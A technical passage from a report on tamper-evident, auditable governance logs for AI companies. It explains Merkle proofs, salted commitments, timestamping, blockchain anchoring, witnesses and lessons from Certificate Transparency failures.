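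Someone must therefore use those two checkpoints in an audit. Crosby and Wallach require at least one auditor to examine each checkpoint the logger issues, but no single auditor has to examine them all. Several organisations can divide the work, each concentrating on the checkpoints its own people received and occasionally exchanging some with the others. An auditor can also safely skip most of the records, because the hashes above them still fix their contents and a later audit can check them.

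They also allow auditors to test a random sample of checkpoints, and say this would almost certainly catch a logger that tampered regularly. A company that tampers only once has a better chance of escaping. If auditors test each checkpoint with probability *p*, and a rollback abandons *m* of them, the company escapes detection with probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ. With *p* at 10 per cent, a logger that abandons 50 checkpoints escapes about one time in 200. The rollback of 7 May abandons two and would go undetected 81 per cent of the time. A governance log produces so few checkpoints that the auditor may as well test every one.

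### What the proofs cost

In Crosby and Wallach's comparison, showing that a randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million events takes an 800 MB trace with a hash chain and a 3 KB proof with their tree. The hash chain requires an average of 40 million hashes at 20 bytes each. The tree requires only the hashes beside the path from the event to the top, and that path gets one step longer each time the log doubles in length.

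They measured this on a prototype. They collected four million events from thirteen of their department's servers over 106 hours and replayed them twenty times to reach 80 million. One core of a 2.4 GHz desktop processor added 1,750 events a second and signed a checkpoint after each. Signing took 83 per cent of the time, and they calculated that the rate would rise to 10,500 events a second if the signing were done elsewhere. The servers had produced about ten events a second.

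The prototype answered auditors quickly as long as the data fitted in memory. It produced 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for events among the latest five million, but only 32 a second for events scattered over the whole log, because it had to find each piece on disk.

The prototype used SHA-1, but new logs shouldn't, because in 2017 researchers produced two different inputs with the same SHA-1 hash. SHA-256 hashes are longer, at 32 bytes each. Under Laurie and colleagues' rules, an inclusion proof in a log of *n* records needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, and a consistency proof needs at most one more. For 80 million records, the limits are 27 and 28 hashes, so either proof takes less than 900 bytes and a company can't reasonably refuse to supply it on grounds of expense.

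### A routine for repeated visits

Cox wrote his account to explain a log that was then planned for the Go programming language, in which developers could check that a software package had not changed since yesterday. The reader he has in mind suspects the operator of wanting to leave things out, or to enter something today and remove it tomorrow. Such a reader needs to remember only two values, the length N and the top hash T of the latest log seen, and follows a fixed procedure before accepting any record:

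1. If the record's number lies beyond N, ask the company for its newest signed length and top hash.
2. Ask for a consistency proof from the remembered checkpoint to the new one. If it fails, stop and raise the alarm.
3. Remember the new length and top hash in place of the old.
4. Ask for an inclusion proof of the record under the remembered checkpoint, and accept the record only if the proof is valid.

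In October the auditor has length six and T₆ stored, and the company presents the incident report as record 7. Since 7 is more than 6, the auditor fetches the checkpoint for length eight, checks A, B and C as before, stores T₈, and only then looks at the inclusion proof for the report. The auditor has to check the old checkpoint before replacing it, because an auditor who just adopted the newest checkpoint each time would not notice that the log had been rewritten.

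An auditor should depart from this routine in two ways. The first is to ask for the latest checkpoint on every visit, whereas Cox's reader fetches a new one only when a record lies beyond the old one. Otherwise, an auditor who remembered a log of eight records and asked only about record 3 would receive a valid proof even if the company was by then showing everyone else a log of six.

The other change is to keep old checkpoints, which take up only a few lines of text each. Crosby and Wallach note that an auditor can safely discard a checkpoint after connecting it to a newer one. This is true for detecting changes, but the old checkpoint may be the auditor's only evidence that record 2 existed in March and not just by October.

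The routine cannot by itself expose a company that shows different logs to different people, as Laurie and colleagues concede.

A company can answer such requests without special software. Cox suggests that the server publish the tree's hashes in fixed blocks, called tiles, and let readers pick out the hashes they need. For a log of 100 million records, a typical proof then requires downloading about 24 kB, which is far more than the bare hashes but still small. The tiles are ordinary files that never change once full, so other people can keep copies and continue serving them if the company's server disappears.

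### Asking for every incident

An inclusion proof can show that a particular incident report is in the log. The auditor may also want to know that the log contains no *other* incident reports about the same model, which is harder to prove. *Verifiable Data Structures* (Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter, 2015) calls a proof of absence "impractical" for an ordinary log. The auditor has to go through all the records to confirm that one is absent.

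Crosby and Wallach found a way around this called Merkle aggregation. Whoever enters a record can flag it, and the logger flags every group that contains a flagged record. The flags go into the hashes, so nobody can remove one later without changing the top hash.

Suppose the example company flags everything that went wrong, namely the failed evaluation in record 2 and the incident in record 7. The pairs 1–2 and 7–8 then carry a flag, as do both groups of four, but the pairs 3–4 and 5–6 do not. When the auditor asks for all flagged records, the company sends records 2 and 7 in full, and only hashes for record 1, the pair 3–4, the pair 5–6 and record 8. The auditor checks that none of those four hashes carries a flag and that the records and hashes combine to give the top hash in the checkpoint. If so, the company has not held back a flagged record.

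A group's flag can hold the earliest and latest dates among its records, or the highest value of a field such as the number of failures, instead of a simple yes or no. The auditor can then ask for every record from April, or every test with more than ten failures. The company has to choose these attributes when it starts the log, because every hash includes them.

The method depends on employees flagging records honestly. If an employee enters the incident of 5 May as routine maintenance and doesn't flag it, the list will omit it and the proof will still be valid. A flag that a program computes from the record by a published rule is safer than one an employee sets by hand, because the auditor can recompute it for any record the company produces.

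The same flags let a company discard old records without losing the auditor's confidence. The company marks the records it must keep, deletes the rest, and retains a hash for each deleted block to show that nothing in it was marked. In one of Crosby and Wallach's tests, the logger kept 1.92 per cent of four million events and could drop 95.1 per cent of the tree. The logger could then no longer produce proofs for checkpoints that fell within a deleted block, so auditors have to use those checkpoints before the deletion.

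### Opening confidential records one field at a time

In Reilly's scheme for confidential fields, the company hashes each field of a record separately, with its own salt. For a field with a given name and value, it computes

*c* = H(name ‖ 0 ‖ salt ‖ 0 ‖ value).

The result *c* is the field's commitment. The company builds a small, separate Merkle tree from each record's commitments, and the record in the log holds the commitments and the tree's top hash.

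Record 2 might have fields for the capability tested, the number of failures and the team that ran the test. If the auditor asks only for the number of failures, the company sends that field's name, value and salt, with a short inclusion proof. Reilly requires four checks:

1. Recompute the commitment from the name, salt and value.
2. Follow the inclusion proof from the commitment to the top hash for the record's fields.
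3. Confirm that the record in the log contains this top hash.
4. Confirm that the record itself stands under a checkpoint.

An auditor who skips the last two checks learns only that somebody signed a value. The hash includes the field's name so that the company cannot present a "3" from the mitigations field as the number of failures.

Without the salt, an outsider could easily work out some fields from their hashes. An evaluation result is either "pass" or "fail", so a journalist could hash both words and see which one matches. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective Disclosure Mechanics* gives the example of a person's age, which takes at most 83 attempts to guess if it is known to be between 18 and 100. A salt of 128 random bits prevents this, because the guesser would have to try every possible salt with every possible value.

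The protection lasts only as long as the salt stays secret. Anyone who obtains the salt for a field with two possible values can find the right one in at most two attempts. For the same reason, the company must never use a salt twice. If all its evaluation results shared a salt, opening one result to a customer would reveal that salt and let the customer work out all the others. Reilly's draft is inconsistent about whether a value from a small set can still be guessed after the company destroys the salt. It can't, because nobody can test a guess without the salt, provided the salt was truly random and no copy survives.

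Ordinary inclusion proofs have the same weakness in a milder form. The proof for record 7 includes *ℓ*₈, the plain hash of record 8. A customer who suspects that record 8 reports a suspension could hash likely versions of it and check whether any match *ℓ*₈. One salted commitment inside the record prevents this, because the customer cannot guess the commitment.

The draft's formula needs one repair before an auditor relies on it. Zero bytes separate the salt from the value, but a random salt can also contain a zero byte, and the draft sets only a minimum salt length. If the company encodes values in CBOR, the format of the draft's records, it can choose a salt that makes the boundary ambiguous and later open the same commitment as either 5 or 65,541. Fixing the salt's length in the published format removes the problem.

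*RFC 9901*, by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, avoids this problem. It applies the same idea to signed digital credentials, so that somebody can show an address without showing a date of birth. Its method puts the salt, name and value in a structured list and hashes the encoded list, so it is clear where each part ends. Unlike Reilly's draft, *RFC 9901* has been through the IETF's review and is on its standards track.

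But their standard hides more than an auditor would like. It conceals the names of unopened fields and permits decoys, which are random hashes that correspond to no field, so nobody can count the real ones. That suits a private person showing a credential to a stranger, but an auditor needs to know which of a company's fields remain closed in order to ask for them, so Reilly's format publishes the list of names. The list can itself reveal information, since anyone who sees a field called "risk waiver" can infer that somebody granted one. Reilly addresses this by giving every record the same set of fields, even if the company has nothing to put in some of them.

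## Timestamps and witnesses outside the company's control

The auditor in the example happened to receive a checkpoint on 27 March. An auditor whom a regulator appoints in October has no checkpoint that old and can't rely on one from the company's files, because the company could have backdated it. This auditor needs a record that an outsider has held since the spring.

### Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps

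An inventor who wants to prove when she had an idea can write it in a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages and have a notary stamp it periodically. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) looked for a way to do the same for computer files. The simplest method is a service that keeps a dated copy of every document. Customers can keep the contents private by sending only a hash. The service doesn't have to store anything if it signs the hash together with the date and returns the result to the customer. But a customer could still bribe the service to sign a false date.

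Their remedy makes every certificate depend on earlier ones. For request number *n*, the service signs

*C*ₙ = (*n*, *t*ₙ, *id*ₙ, *y*ₙ; *L*ₙ),

where *t*ₙ is the time, *id*ₙ the customer's number and *y*ₙ the hash. The link *L*ₙ repeats details of the previous request and adds a hash of the previous link:

*L*ₙ = (*t*ₙ₋₁, *id*ₙ₋₁, *y*ₙ₋₁, H(*L*ₙ₋₁)).

The service also tells each customer which customer came next. Suppose the AI company submits its checkpoint on 27 March, and the next customer is a patent lawyer. The auditor can call the lawyer and ask for her certificate, which should contain the company's hash. If the service agrees in October to certify a different hash for 27 March, the lawyer's certificate will still contain the original hash. The service also can't issue a certificate for a future date, because it doesn't yet know which hashes other customers will submit just before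 then.

The service could still invent a series of customers so long that the auditor gives up calling them. Publishing the latest hash in a newspaper makes this much harder, because an invented series would have to lead to a hash that libraries already hold on paper. A company called Surety began using the scheme in 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) has photographs of Haber in 2018 with Surety's then-current hash in the New York Times.

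### Timestamping authorities

A timestamping authority offers a simpler service that needs no links between customers. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually known as RFC 3161, sets out the standard procedure. The company sends a hash, and the authority returns a token that contains the hash, the time, a serial number and the authority's signature. The authority must sign with a key that it uses only for timestamps.

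The auditor gets the checkpoint and the token from the company, and the authority's public key from a source the company doesn't control. He then does the following:

1. Hash the checkpoint and compare the result with the hash in the token.
2. Check the authority's signature, and that nobody has revoked its key.
3. Read the time and add the margin of error to get the latest possible moment.

*Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better, so a timestamp's margin of error is usually too small to matter in an audit of governance records.

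The authority checks only that the hash has the right length, so it will also timestamp a false record. The auditor must also find out who runs the authority, because Adams and colleagues allow an organisation to use one for internal purposes. A token from the AI company's own authority is no better evidence than a date the company typed itself.

### Anchoring in a public blockchain

Bitcoin's public ledger exists in many copies around the world, and rewriting an old part of it would take an enormous amount of computation. A company can therefore put a hash there for an auditor to find, which is called anchoring. Todd's *OpenTimestamps announcement* describes free software that does this. The software combines many people's hashes in a Merkle tree and puts only the top hash into a Bitcoin transaction, so one transaction can timestamp any number of documents.

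The company gives the auditor the checkpoint and a small proof file, which lists bytes to add and hashes to compute. The auditor follows the list to compute the top hash for one block of Bitcoin transactions. He then gets that block's 80-byte header from his own copy of the Bitcoin software, checks that it contains the same hash, and reads the time in it. Todd considers this time very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day.

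A Bitcoin transaction can take hours, so public "calendar" servers accept a hash within about a second and supply the rest of the proof later. OpenTimestamps offers these servers free and without registration (*A timestamping proof standard*). A calendar server can't forge a timestamp, but it can shut down, so the company should download the complete proof while the server is still running.

Agent Flight Recorder, the logging system of Bindschaedler and colleagues, uses a program of about 30 lines on an Ethereum-compatible blockchain. It divides the log into batches called epochs, builds a Merkle tree over each, and combines the tree's top hash *M*ₜ with the value for the previous epoch:

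*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁).

The blockchain program stores *R*ₜ with the epoch's number, the sender's address, the time and a pointer to the previous value. It stores none of the log's contents. An auditor with a record and its proof can recompute *R*ₜ and compare it with the stored value without asking the company.

| Service | What the company supplies | What the auditor gets elsewhere | What must match |
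|---|---|---|---|
| Linked timestamps | Checkpoint and certificate | The next customer's certificate, or a newspaper | The checkpoint's hash and the copy in the next certificate |
| Timestamping authority | Checkpoint and token | The authority's public key | The checkpoint's hash and the hash in the signed token |
| OpenTimestamps | Checkpoint and proof file | The header of a Bitcoin block | The recomputed top hash and the one in the header |
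| Agent Flight Recorder | Record and proof | The value stored on the blockchain | The recomputed *R*ₜ and the stored one |

In tests on 10,000 synthetic events, the full system recorded each event in a median of 47.6 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain text log. At the end of each epoch of 100 events, it took roughly 30 milliseconds to build the tree and sign the transaction. The researchers also sent 100 real transactions to a test network to measure the processing fees. They did not test a timestamping authority, which they say may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have agreed in advance whom to trust. An AI company and its regulator could easily agree on one. For an auditor, the blockchain's main advantage is that he can look up the company's latest entry himself.

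### What date a timestamp proves

A timestamp proves that a hash existed no later than a certain time. If the first timestamp covering record 5, which lists a passed evaluation on 24 March, is from the evening of 27 March, then the record existed by that evening. The test itself could have taken place on 24 March, on the morning of 27 March, or not at all.

This is still enough to expose a full rewrite. If the company changes record 2 in October and recomputes everything, the hash of the first six records changes, and the company has no March timestamp for the new hash. Any timestamp it buys in October will have October's date. The risk assessment that the company wrote in May and dated 18 March has the same problem. If the company was timestamping its log every day, it should have a timestamp from 18 or 19 March that covers the assessment. Haber and Stornetta conclude that a timestamp is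 generally evidence only against backdating.

The company can show that a record did *not* exist before a certain time by including a value in it that nobody could have predicted, such as the hash of the latest Bitcoin block. If record 5 contains the hash of a block from noon on 24 March, somebody finished writing the record after noon. If the record also has a timestamp from that evening, the auditor knows to within half a day when it was finished.

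The event may still be older than the record. An employee could run the test in February and write it up on 24 March with that day's block hash. For telephone calls, Haber and Stornetta avoid this problem by having the exchange require information from the previous call before connecting the next, so each call is timestamped as it happens. Similarly, an evaluation could use the block hash to select the model's questions from a large collection. The answers would then be no older than the block, although the company could still repeat the test and record only the best result.

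### The window before the next timestamp

A company that timestamps its log every midnight can change anything it has written since the previous midnight without anybody outside being able to tell. If it enters the incident at ten in the morning on 5 May, it has fourteen hours to reword or remove the record, which is much less time than it had before. To conceal the incident, it has to act by midnight, perhaps before it knows how serious the incident was or whether anybody outside has noticed.

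More frequent anchoring shortens this window but costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated the cost for 100,000 events, at one event per second and with assumed prices for the processing fees:

| Events per anchor | Window | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network that settles on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
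| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

A company should anchor its governance log at fixed time intervals rather than after a fixed number of events. The example log gained eight records in about two months, so an epoch of 100 records would take more than two years to fill, and the company could rewrite the log until then. At the same assumed prices, daily anchoring would cost about $2,500 a year on Ethereum. On the cheaper network, it would cost less than a dollar a year, and hourly anchoring would cost about $20, so cost doesn't justify a long window.

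Kamimura suggests anchoring the log hourly or daily, depending on the risk. He recommends this even when a separate service runs the log, because that service could rebuild the whole log or collude with the company. Reilly requires an extra checkpoint after an incident, but it needs no timestamp until the next daily timestamp. Until then, the company can still rewrite its record of the incident unless an outsider has saved the checkpoint.

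A company can also lengthen the window by skipping a day's anchor and blaming an outage. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that someone outside the company must watch whether the anchors arrive on time.

Reilly is right that no record should count as verified without anchoring, even one that is six hours old, because the company can still change it. Besides the timestamp and the archived checkpoint, he would like the independent archive to hold the log itself, without the confidential contents. That copy matters because a timestamped hash can't restore records the company has lost or destroyed.

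Under Reilly's rules, the auditor must be able to fetch this evidence without a login from the log's operator. Reilly also recommends at least two independent services of each kind. If they fail at the same time, he wants the auditor to treat it as a failed check, not a temporary technical fault.

### Several histories, all with good timestamps

Todd gives the example of someone who wants to prove what a colleague said in an online chat last year. A timestamp on the chat log isn't conclusive, because the person presenting it could have timestamped two conflicting versions at the time and kept both until he knew which one he needed.

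An AI company could do the same with record 2. On 9 March it writes one version in which the model fails and another in which it passes, and has both timestamped. In October it presents whichever version suits it, with a genuine timestamp from March. If three records were in doubt, the company would need eight versions of the log, but it could combine them all in one Merkle tree and pay for a single timestamp.

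The same trick defeats a check for truncation. Suppose the auditor asks for a timestamped checkpoint from every day since March. A company that cuts records 7 and 8 in October has no six-record checkpoint for June, because its log already held eight records by then. But if it also kept a six-record version from 5 May onwards and had that timestamped every day, it can produce a full set.

If the company timestamped two versions of a record and shows the auditor only one, the auditor can't find the other by asking the timestamping authority for everything the company submitted, because RFC 3161 forbids the authority to name the customer in its tokens. OpenTimestamps doesn't help either, because it mixes the company's hashes with everyone else's and doesn't attach names to them.

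The log therefore needs one fixed public identity under which outsiders can find every checkpoint. Agent Flight Recorder uses the address of the blockchain program together with the address from which the company sends its entries. If two entries are for the same epoch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour. The auditor can also see how many epochs there are, so a company that presents a shorter log has to explain the missing ones.

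A dishonest company could create two identities and reveal only one in October. To prevent this, the company must tell outsiders, before it starts the log, which identity it will use, for example in a contract with a customer or a filing with a regulator. An auditor who learns the identity only at the audit can't rule out that there were others.

### Two checkpoints of the same length

Many logs send signed checkpoints directly to their users instead of putting them on a blockchain. The company could then create a split view by keeping one log for the regulator and another for its customers. In October, for example, it could send the regulator a checkpoint for the eight genuine records and send customers a checkpoint for eight records in which the seventh falsely reports routine maintenance.

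But if they compare the checkpoints, they will see that both have the same length and a valid company signature but different top hashes. A log that only grows has only one top hash at each length, so the two checkpoints together are proof of misconduct. Anyone with the public key can verify this without the company's cooperation. The company could reply that a thief stole its key or that it restored an old backup by mistake, but either would also be a serious finding.

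A contradiction between two checkpoints is harder to show when their lengths differ. The people comparing them need a consistency proof from the company's server, and the company may claim that the server is down. It is simpler if everyone asks for a checkpoint of the same length.

*Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, by Dowling, Günther and colleagues, proves that these comparisons are sound as long as nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Crosby and Wallach had proved similar results, but they assumed that every top hash came from a real list of records. The proofs by Dowling and colleagues don't need that assumption, which an auditor can't be sure holds when the company supplies the hash.

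Their analysis leaves out threats in which somebody fails to act. A split view is one of these, because it succeeds only if nobody compares checkpoints. Engineers call the exchange of checkpoints gossip. For websites' certificates, Dowling and colleagues describe schemes in which browsers pass what they have received to websites or to an auditor they trust. An AI company's regulator and business customers could exchange checkpoints by email once a month. The auditor should check that the customers' contracts allow this, since a confidentiality clause could help a company hide that it keeps two logs.

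### What a witness does

A witness makes the comparison routinely, each time the company issues a checkpoint. It keeps the length and top hash of the last checkpoint it signed for this log. When the company submits a new one, the witness does the following:

1. Check the company's signature with the key registered for this log.
2. Refuse the checkpoint if it is shorter than the last one. If it is the same length but has a different top hash, keep both as evidence.
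3. If it is longer, check the consistency proof from the last checkpoint to the new one.
4. Save the new length and top hash.
5. Sign the checkpoint with the date, and publish the signature.

The witness has to save the checkpoint before signing it. Otherwise, a crash between the two steps could leave it with no record of what it signed, and it might later sign a conflicting version. An Internet-Draft on records for AI agents, posted on the IETF server, requires witnesses to publish their signatures somewhere the log's operator doesn't control.

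A witness that had signed the checkpoints of 5 and 6 May would refuse to sign after the rollback of 7 May, in which the company replaced the record of the incident with one of routine maintenance. The witness sees only hashes, so it can't learn what the incident was or tell whether the records are true.

Old signatures remain valid, so in October the company could hand over only six records, with a checkpoint that the witness signed in March. The auditor therefore has to ask the witness directly for its latest checkpoint, which shows that the log has eight records. He should also ask for a list of every log the company has registered, in case there is a second one under another name.

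### How many witnesses must sign

A single witness could be dishonest or its server could fail, so a log may have *n* witnesses and require signatures from any *k* of them. To get two conflicting checkpoints signed, the company needs *k* signatures on each, or 2*k* in all. Because there are only *n* witnesses, at least 2*k* − *n* of them must sign both, which an honest witness never does. If four of five witnesses must sign, the company needs at least three dishonest ones.

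| Signatures required out of 5 | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

If only two of the five witnesses have to sign, the company can show one version of the log to two of them and a different version to two others, and get both signed even if all four are honest. Preventing this requires signatures from a majority, which is at least three. Requiring all five gives the best protection against dishonesty, but then one unavailable witness can stop the log.

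The formula works only if everyone uses the same list of five. If the company can give its customers one list and the regulator another, it can find separate witnesses for each version. The auditor should get the list the same way as the public key, from an outsider who has had it since the start.

The auditor also needs to know how many witnesses to ask for their latest checkpoint. If four of five signed the checkpoint of length eight, at most one did not, so asking two is enough if all five are honest. If two might lie, he has to ask four.

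### Who pays the witnesses

halo-record, a free Python package by Brian Kuan, logs the actions of AI agents in a hash chain. Because a company can recompute such a chain, as Halo's project page acknowledges, the package can deposit the number of records and the latest hash with a witness. Anyone can run one, but a company that runs its own proves nothing to its customers. Kuan wrote in July 2026, in a *Show HN* post on the forum Hacker News, that he was working on an outside witness next. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, he intends to fund the project with a hosted witness service.

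A witness that receives only a count and a hash can do less than one that checks consistency proofs. A hash chain has no short consistency proof, so this witness can't tell whether the next deposit extends the log or replaces part of it. But it can keep every deposit, and an auditor with the full log can later check them all against it.

A witness cannot reveal an incident that nobody recorded, so Halo's page goes too far when it says that a witness provides completeness. Another draft on the IETF server uses the more careful phrase completeness "against an external anchor".

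Kuan told Help Net Security that companies adopt such logs because "it closes deals." If so, a hosted witness's customers are likely to be the companies it is supposed to watch. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but a witness's work requires almost none of the judgement that auditing does. If a witness signs two conflicting checkpoints, the signatures prove that it did so.

A witness that wanted to please a customer could also help in ways that are harder to detect. It could delete its copy of the checkpoint of length eight, and the auditor might not find out if the witness had never published its signature on that checkpoint. It could also ignore a missing week or let the company register a second log. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a single witness that the company chose, pays and can dismiss, unless the witness publishes everything it signs.

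Several witnesses help only if they are independent of each other as well as of the company. If one firm runs three of the five, the company can get the three dishonest signatures it needs by bribing that firm alone. Reilly gives a similar warning about timestamping services and archives that the log's operator secretly controls. The auditor should find out who owns each witness, who pays it and who can end its contract.

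In Haber and Stornetta's second scheme, the customer doesn't choose the signers. The document's hash is fed into a random-number formula to pick *k* other customers, who must each sign the date. If a fraction *ε* of all customers would cheat, a dishonest customer has to try about *ε*⁻ᵏ documents before finding one whose signers would all cheat. With half of them dishonest and *k* = 20, that is about a million. An AI company could quickly try a million versions of one record by changing a random salt each time, so *k* would have to be much larger, and few logs will have that many witnesses.

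A regulator could instead keep a small panel of witnesses, assign them by lot and pay them from a levy on all AI companies. Rival AI companies could also witness one another's logs, since the work takes little effort and they have little reason to protect a competitor. But if every company relies on its rivals to witness its own log, each will sooner or later want a favour in return for witnessing theirs.

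## What public tamper-evident logs have caught and missed

Most of the practical experience with these checks comes from Certificate Transparency, the public logs of websites' certificates. Its records are simpler than an AI company's, but the logs are enormous, and the people who run and read them discuss the logs' failures on open mailing lists.

### Who writes, who watches and who can punish

A browser accepts that it has reached a bank's real website when the site presents a certificate signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that the browser's maker trusts. Somebody who breaks into an authority can issue themselves a certificate for the bank. Attackers broke into an authority called DigiNotar and used its signing key to produce hundreds of false certificates. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, explains that Certificate Transparency aims to make such certificates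 visible rather than prevent them.

Authorities submit their certificates to several logs. Each log's operator promises, in a signed receipt, to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. Browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without enough receipts, so an authority has to log a certificate for it to work in those browsers. Programs called monitors download the logs, recompute the hashes and look for certificates that a website's owner never ordered. Browser makers can punish an authority or a log operator by withdrawing trust.

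### One wrong bit in 65 million entries

At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, a monitor called Cert Spotter raised an alarm about Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021), written by Cert Spotter's author, describes the incident. The monitor had downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 entries and computed their top hash, which differed from the one in DigiCert's signed checkpoint for that length. Google's monitoring found the fault the same day.

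Andrew Ayer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066. DigiCert then reported that one bit had changed before it signed the checkpoint. To test this, Ayer computed the correct hash of the entry and flipped the bits of that hash one at a time until the result fitted the tree. He posted both hashes to the mailing list, and they differ only in the last bit of the first byte.

DigiCert couldn't repair the log. It would have had to find a certificate that matched the wrong hash, which nobody can do, or sign a second checkpoint for the same log length, which would have looked like a split view. On 9 July, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) announced that Chrome would retire the log on 21 July, three weeks after the alarm. O'Brien found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault, and a hardware error or a cosmic ray can flip a bit. Website owners with receipts embedded in their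 certificates didn't have to do anything, because those certificates also carried receipts from other logs.

If one bit of the stored hash of record 2 in the example log flipped by accident, it would at first look like an edit. Ayer's test would distinguish the two, because rewriting the record changes about half the bits of its hash, and a company can't feasibly find a rewrite that changes only one. The test is less reassuring if the bit flipped in the record's text. The characters "1" and "3" also differ by a single bit in the usual encoding, so a change from three failures to one could be an accident or a deliberate falsification.

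Chrome could drop the damaged Yeti log because other logs held the same certificates. An AI company has only one governance log, so if that log were damaged, the company would have to keep it and add a record explaining the fault.

### How WoSign's false dates came out

From 1 January 2016, industry rules barred certificate authorities from issuing website certificates that used SHA-1, a weak hash function. WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, kept issuing them and backdated them to December 2015 so that browsers would still accept them.

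Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* describes a certificate for my.xbniao.com that is dated 20 December 2015 but contains a log's receipt from 18 January 2016. WoSign must have signed the certificate after it got the receipt, so the certificate's date is false. The receipt sets an earliest date for the certificate, as a Bitcoin block hash would for a governance record. Two more certificates contain receipts from January. Another three contain receipts from 31 December, which prove that WoSign backdated them too, but not that it signed them after the deadline.

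For the rest, Mozilla had to argue from patterns. It found 939 SHA-1 certificates that used one particular template, nearly all dated on working days in China. But 62 were dated 20 December 2015, a Sunday, when WoSign's staff would not normally have been at work. Some of the suspect certificates also had a twin for the same website that used a newer hash function. The twin for congfubao.com was dated 5 January, and its receipt was 17 seconds later than the one in the certificate supposedly issued in December.

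The logs proved backdating in six cases, and the calendar evidence and the twin certificates made it very likely in the other 56. WoSign eventually admitted to backdating 64 certificates and described 47 of them as "normal SHA-1 orders."

The first of the January receipts dates from 4 January 2016, so evidence of the backdating was available to anyone for almost six months before the backdating became public on 1 July. It came out because a researcher tested the automatic issuing service of StartCom, another authority that WoSign had bought. He found that he could get a WoSign certificate dated the previous December by changing one value in a request. Wilson reproduces Christiaan Ottow's public report in *WoSign issued SHA-1 SSL certs and backdated the issuance date*. After this discovery, investigators knew what to look for in the logs.

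In October, Mozilla decided that Firefox would reject any certificate that WoSign or StartCom issued after the 21st, and Apple took similar action against one of WoSign's signing certificates, according to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry body. Mozilla (2016) also stopped accepting audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign. Google had already said that a competent auditor should have caught many of WoSign's earlier violations.

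The public logs didn't help with another of WoSign's failures, because they contained the certificates but no record of how WoSign had checked the applicants. For a few months in 2015, WoSign had let applicants prove control of a website in an unsafe way. It listed 72 affected certificates, but a customer said his was missing. WoSign then conceded that it couldn't guarantee the list, because its system had never recorded the relevant detail.

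Checking for false dates has since become routine. The rules now require a certificate's start date to fall within 48 hours of its signing, and volunteers have written software that compares the date with the receipts. certSIGN, another authority, reported 14 certificates that failed this comparison. An auditor could set a similar limit for governance records. The example company's backdated risk assessment would then fail automatically, even if nobody suspected it.

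### Promises that log operators didn't keep

The receipts let outsiders detect when an operator accepted a certificate and then never added it to the log, which hash trees can't show. Anyone who has a receipt can wait until the deadline for adding the certificate passes and then ask for an inclusion proof. If the operator can't supply one, the receipt is signed evidence that it broke its promise. Google runs this check for Chrome.

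In March 2025 the check failed for several of DigiCert's logs. DigiCert gave its account in a thread started by Blevins (2025), *DigiCert working to address log issues*. The logs began to slow down on 3 March because their databases were too small for the number of certificates arriving. Google emailed on 17 March to say that the logs were missing their deadlines. The email took 19 hours to reach the engineers responsible, who reported that evening that they had noticed no major problem. DigiCert's systems had been sending warnings about one log, Nessie2025, for over a week, but nobody acted on them until 31 March. DigiCert blamed the delay on too many alerts, too little training and unclear responsibility.

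Two of the logs, Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1, eventually stopped accepting certificates, but Chrome's checks kept finding ones that DigiCert had promised to add and hadn't. *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2025) announced on 31 March that Chrome would retire both from 14 April, four weeks after Google's first email. A third log, Nessie2025, had lost certificates, and DeBlasio (2025) retired it a day later in *Retiring DigiCert Nessie2025 in Chrome*. DigiCert also warned that a fourth log, Yeti 2025, might fail in the same way. In July, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) announced that Chrome would retire it too, because of unrecoverable errors.

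Outsiders often notice such failures before the operator does. Stradling (2024), writing on behalf of another log in *Sabre 2025h1 MMD violation*, said his team first learned of its missed deadline from an email from Ayer. The team had been collecting the relevant figures but had not set an alarm.

Google noticed when its own Aviator log fell behind in October 2016. Hadfield (2016), in *Google Aviator incident under investigation*, reported that certificates had waited up to 26.2 hours to be added to the log, about two hours over the limit. Google's Chrome team then had to decide whether to penalise its own company's log. One member, Ryan Sleevi, saw a case for removing the log so that nobody could suspect Google of favouring itself, but most people who replied thought a first, brief delay deserved a warning.

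A receipt can expose only the omission of its own certificate. On 6 August 2023, Chrome and the internet company Cloudflare separately found that another DigiCert log had failed to add certificates it had accepted five days earlier. Thompson (2023) reported in *Retiring DigiCert Nessie2023* that the known cases all fell within one half-hour, but could not say how many others there were.

### Twenty-three failures and no proven cheat

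In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025. He calls 16 of them fatal, meaning that the log could not continue.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The operator never added a certificate it had promised to add | 6 | 6 |
| The operator added certificates late | 5 | 0 |
| The log was unavailable for several days | 5 | 3 |
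| The operator signed contradictory checkpoints | 4 | 4 |
| The operator lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry didn't match its hash | 1 | 1 |
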